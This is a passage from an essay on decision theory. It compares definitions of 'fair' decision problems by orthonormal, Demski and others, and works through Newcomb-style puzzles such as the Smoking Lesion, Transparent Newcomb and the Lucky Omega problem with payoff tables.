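- A **fair agent** is an agent whose probabilities depend only on its estimates of what would happen in a finite number of fair environments. Any players there who aren't in the original game must be fair agents.
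- A **fair problem** is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other players are fair agents.

On these definitions, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a second player who decides whether to fill the box based on her estimate of what the first player will do. PrudentBot is fair because a program that always defects is a fair agent. MetaBlueEyedBot appears not to be fair, because it relies on estimates of a game with BlueEyedBot, which isn't a fair agent.

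But the definition of a fair agent refers to fair agents, which orthonormal admitted makes it infinitely recursive. To avoid this, he gives each agent a rank, the largest number of environments it considers in making any decision. An agent may consult estimates about an outside player only if that player has a lower rank. A program that always defects has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 2, so PrudentBot still qualifies as fair.

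He worried that this might exclude agents it shouldn't. Suppose two shopkeepers each give credit only to customers who would pay the other shopkeeper. Both respond only to how customers behave, but each would need a lower rank than the other, which is impossible.

The definitions also don't say how an agent must arrive at its estimates. As orthonormal noted, one could cheat by writing BlueEyedBot into the estimates. An opponent could assume that brown-eyed players always defect, and then cooperate with everyone it expects to cooperate. Its moves would still formally depend only on its estimates. Requiring accurate estimates would help, but an honest opponent with limited computing power may still misjudge a program because its code is convoluted. orthonormal wasn't sure that his definitions excluded MetaBlueEyedBot in general.

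These definitions seem to allow the evil game against a theory T, if T's followers are fair agents. The second player can be an opponent who works out which button a follower of T would press, and the payoff table can then reward the first player for pressing the other button.

Forum writers have also disagreed about whether followers of FDT-like theories are fair opponents. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose an agent would accept $1 from a stone with a demand for $9 painted on it, but would refuse the same split from a player who reasons. A defender of these theories said that this game is outside the class of fair problems, because the proposer's payoff depends on her algorithm. A critic replied that the agent then isn't a fair agent either, so its theory doesn't qualify to be called the best on fair problems.

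By orthonormal's standard, whether the agent is fair depends on how it tells the stone from the player. It might check whether the proposer would still demand $9 from someone who refuses anything below $5, as the stone would but a player who wanted money wouldn't. An agent that relied on this test could be fair, because the test concerns behaviour in another fair game, but an agent that simply recognized stones would not be.

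One reader doubted that agents should care whether a problem is fair. An agent has to work out from its observations what situation it might be in, and announcing a thought experiment doesn't change what the agent should have expected. On this view, it should prepare for situations according to how much they matter to it.

### What the agent believes

Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* defines a decision problem so that it includes what the agent believes when it chooses. Under the typed scheme of 2011, a world could query a strategy with an observation. Demski's problems instead query a function that takes a state of belief and a list of available actions, and returns an action. He calls this function a decision procedure, but it is not a program. The problem then returns a world, which is a record of what happened. It can query the function about any number of situations, including imaginary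 ones, but it has no access to the source code.

This rules out the prime game, but the alphabet case is still possible. The predictor can ask the function to choose between an apple and a pear, first with a belief that apples taste better and then with a belief that pears do. After enough questions like these, and without seeing any code, she can pay functions that always choose alphabetically. Demski mentions the option of forbidding problems from making several queries, but this rule would also exclude some predictors he wants to allow.

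Demski thinks it is also deeply unfair to describe a problem incorrectly to an agent and still expect the right answer. He calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's beliefs match what happens when that agent faces the problem. His example of a problem that isn't calibrated is the Smoking Lesion, which resembles Nozick's story about Joe's choice of career. A genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent would enjoy smoking whether or not it had the lesion.

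Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then about 69% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 3% of non-smokers. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking can't change anyone's genes. If 1,000 followers of CDT faced this problem, all of them would smoke and 200 would have the lesion, so the rate among these smokers would be 20%, not 69%. They would be mistaken to believe that the original figures apply to people like themselves.

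Replacing them with agents that never smoke doesn't help, because then 20% of non-smokers have the lesion instead of 3%. For the original figures to hold, people with the lesion must choose differently from people without it. But an agent that has the same beliefs and desires with or without the lesion will choose the same way, or at least with the same probabilities.

One could stipulate that the lesion produces a craving, so that carriers have different desires from non-carriers. But an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, and it suggests that followers of EDT would smoke too.

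Demski contrasts this with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has a mechanical way to put in any agent. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the full box that the predictor asked about, but the game can still be run.

He offers two ways to make calibration exact. **Observation calibration** requires the agent's beliefs after each observation to match the true probabilities given that observation. It sets no requirement for observations that never occur. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition for every agent, because the predictor may consider what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, even though the two-boxer will never see one. The Smoking Lesion does not meet it for agents who follow CDT.

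This condition causes the same trouble for EDT as Lewis's player who was certain of his own rationality did, because EDT can't evaluate an action the agent is sure not to take. One solution Demski likes is to give the agent a trembling hand, so that it takes every action with at least a tiny probability.

**Subjective-state calibration** requires an agent to have accurate beliefs every time it is queried, including when a predictor is only imagining it. The usual version of Transparent Newcomb fails this requirement because the predictor makes a two-boxer believe in a full box that doesn't exist. Demski repairs the problem by having the agent believe only that it seems to see a full box and that it may be in the predictor's imagination.

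This can change what CDT recommends. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and cares about the real player's money in either case. Leaving the $1,000 costs the player that amount if the agent is real, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B if the agent is imaginary. The average gain is $499,500, so CDT recommends taking only box B. Demski considers it a drawback that the definition must specify how agents should assign probabilities to being real or imaginary.

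Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general, though he allows that the two conditions might be equally expressive. If we also judge agents by their average payoff, UDT gives the best policy for any observation-calibrated problem. But UDT requires the probabilities from before the agent observed anything, and the problem doesn't supply them. So, as in the 2014 result about UDT and provability, no single version of UDT is best for every problem.

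The ban on reading source code and the requirement of accurate beliefs exclude different cases:

| Case | Does the payoff require reading the code? | Are the agent's beliefs accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, correctly described | no | yes |
| Smoking Lesion with a follower of CDT | no | no |
| Prime game, program 1011 knows its number is composite | yes | yes |
| Prime game, program 1011 believes its number is prime | yes | no |

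Calibration and the ban on payoffs that depend on source code can't replace each other. Program 1011 can know everything about the prime game and still get nothing, and the follower of CDT has false beliefs in a problem where nothing examines its code.

Whether a problem is calibrated also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. Demski thinks we can fairly compare two theories on a problem if it is calibrated for both, even if it isn't for a third. He usually takes a failure of calibration as a good sign for the theory, because agents who follow it can never face that problem and so can't do badly in it. But he expects that the failure sometimes reflects badly on the theory.

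Lewis would have objected to this requirement. In a passage that Demski quotes, he argued that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that someone who designs an agent doesn't build in such flaws on purpose. This is a fair reply for designed agents, but people who misjudge their own habits still need advice. Demski also concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and he would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

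One reader of the essay had the opposite intuition about the two examples. The reader thought that an agent in the Smoking Lesion has some choice, because the correlation is imperfect. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor is perfect and honest, so no one ever sees a full box and takes both, and the reader doubted that taking both was a real option.

### A predictor who draws a program at random

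*Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a forum post, describes a predictor who draws a program at random from a huge but finite list and runs it, without trying to predict the player. If the program takes one box, she puts $1,000,000 in box B. Otherwise she leaves the box empty. The player's program, which is also on the list, receives its own number and the number of the drawn program, so it can tell whether she drew its own code. When she runs the drawn program, she always gives it its own number twice.

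Suppose the numbers match. The predictor has just run the player's code on the input that the player now sees, which makes this look like Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Taking one box seems right. But a programmer who is choosing what to submit gets a different answer:

| Program the predictor draws | Pay for "one-box only if the numbers match" | Pay for "always two-box" |
|---|---|---|
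| "One-box only if the numbers match" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| "Always two-box" | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If any other program is drawn, both of the programmer's options take two boxes and earn the same amount, whether or not the drawn program fills the box. So she should submit the program that always takes two boxes.

The player's own code matters in this game because a random draw can select it, though no rule singles out a particular program. With a long list, the chance of this is so small that one reader put the money at stake at an unfathomably small fraction of a dollar. That makes the problem unimportant in practice, but the disagreement between the program and the programmer remains even if the list is short.

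A commenter illustrated this with just two programs. When the numbers match, one program takes one box and the other takes two. When they don't match, both take two. If the player is the program that sometimes takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 when the predictor draws that program and $1,000 when she draws the other, an average of $500,500. If the player is the program that always takes two boxes, it gets $1,000 when she draws that program and $1,001,000 when she draws the other, an average of $501,000.

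A later version, *Lucky Omega Problem*, replaces the numbers with a simple message. The player sees "YES" if its source code is the same as the drawn program's, and otherwise "NO". The drawn program always sees "YES". The two then play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and only the programmer who submitted the player receives a payoff. Tired after some three million such puzzles, she has submitted a general-purpose agent that reads the problem and tries to maximize her payoff. It sees "YES". The post considers four ways for it to reason:

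- **CDT with uncertainty about who it is.** The drawn program always sees "YES" and the player hardly ever does, so the agent is probably the drawn program. By cooperating, it would help the programmer.
- **FDT.** The agent's choice settles what the drawn program does and perhaps what the player does too, so it should cooperate.
- **Reasoning about all similar programs.** Many programs on the list use the same decision procedure, and the programmer is better off if they all cooperate.
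- **UDT, understood as following the best policy one could have committed to.** The programmer would have done best to submit a program that always defects, so the agent should defect.

Even under the three approaches that recommend cooperating, the programmer should have submitted the program that always defects. In the usual cases, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT recommends the same act that the agent would have committed to in advance, but here it recommends a different one. One commenter saw no deep puzzle, since maximizing the agent's payoff given that it saw "YES" and maximizing its average payoff over all draws are different goals. Another thought UDT was simply right.

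The disagreement also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the agent choosing differently. Suppose the Newcomb version has 1,000 programs on the list, and 500 of them take one box on a match. If the programmer submits a different program, the list stays the same. But if an agent imagines its own program giving a different answer, it also imagines a different list. We can model that by having the predictor run the player itself one time in a thousand, and otherwise toss a coin to decide whether to fill the box:

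| | One-box on a match | Two-box on a match |
|---|---|---|
| The list stays the same | $500,999 | $501,000 |
| The player's entry changes with its choice | $501,499 | $500,500 |

Two-boxing is better by a dollar if the list stays the same, but one-boxing is better by $999 if the entry changes. As the commenter with the two programs pointed out, the case for one-boxing assumes that choosing it adds a one-boxer to the list.

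Demski's definition excludes the problem as originally stated, because under it the world can't check whether two programs' source code matches. It allows both versions in the table, since a world can produce the right odds by querying the agent's function and using random numbers. Anyone who writes the problem in Demski's form therefore has to pick one of these versions, and the version determines which choice earns more.

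orthonormal's definitions are more permissive. Once the predictor has drawn a program, that program always sees the same input and so always does the same thing, which makes it a fair agent. Each draw on its own is then a fair problem. His definitions don't provide for a "YES" or "NO" message, but an agent receives the list of players and could check for itself whether one of them is a copy.

Under the definition used by Bell and colleagues, it matters how the predictor draws a program. If every program is equally likely, every player has the same chance of seeing "YES", and two programs with the same policy get the same average payoff. But *Lucky Omega Problem* makes simpler programs more likely to be drawn, which is meant to make it unlikely that the agent is running inside a longer program that reverses its answer.

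Suppose the programmer's payoffs are those in Howard's prisoner's dilemma, and a program cooperates on "YES" and defects on "NO". When the predictor draws this program, it earns one point less than a program that always defects. Otherwise it earns the same. If a short version has a one in 1,000 chance of being drawn and a padded version has a one in 1,000,000 chance, the padded version earns 0.000999 points more on average. Both versions have the same policy, so the payoff depends on the source code.
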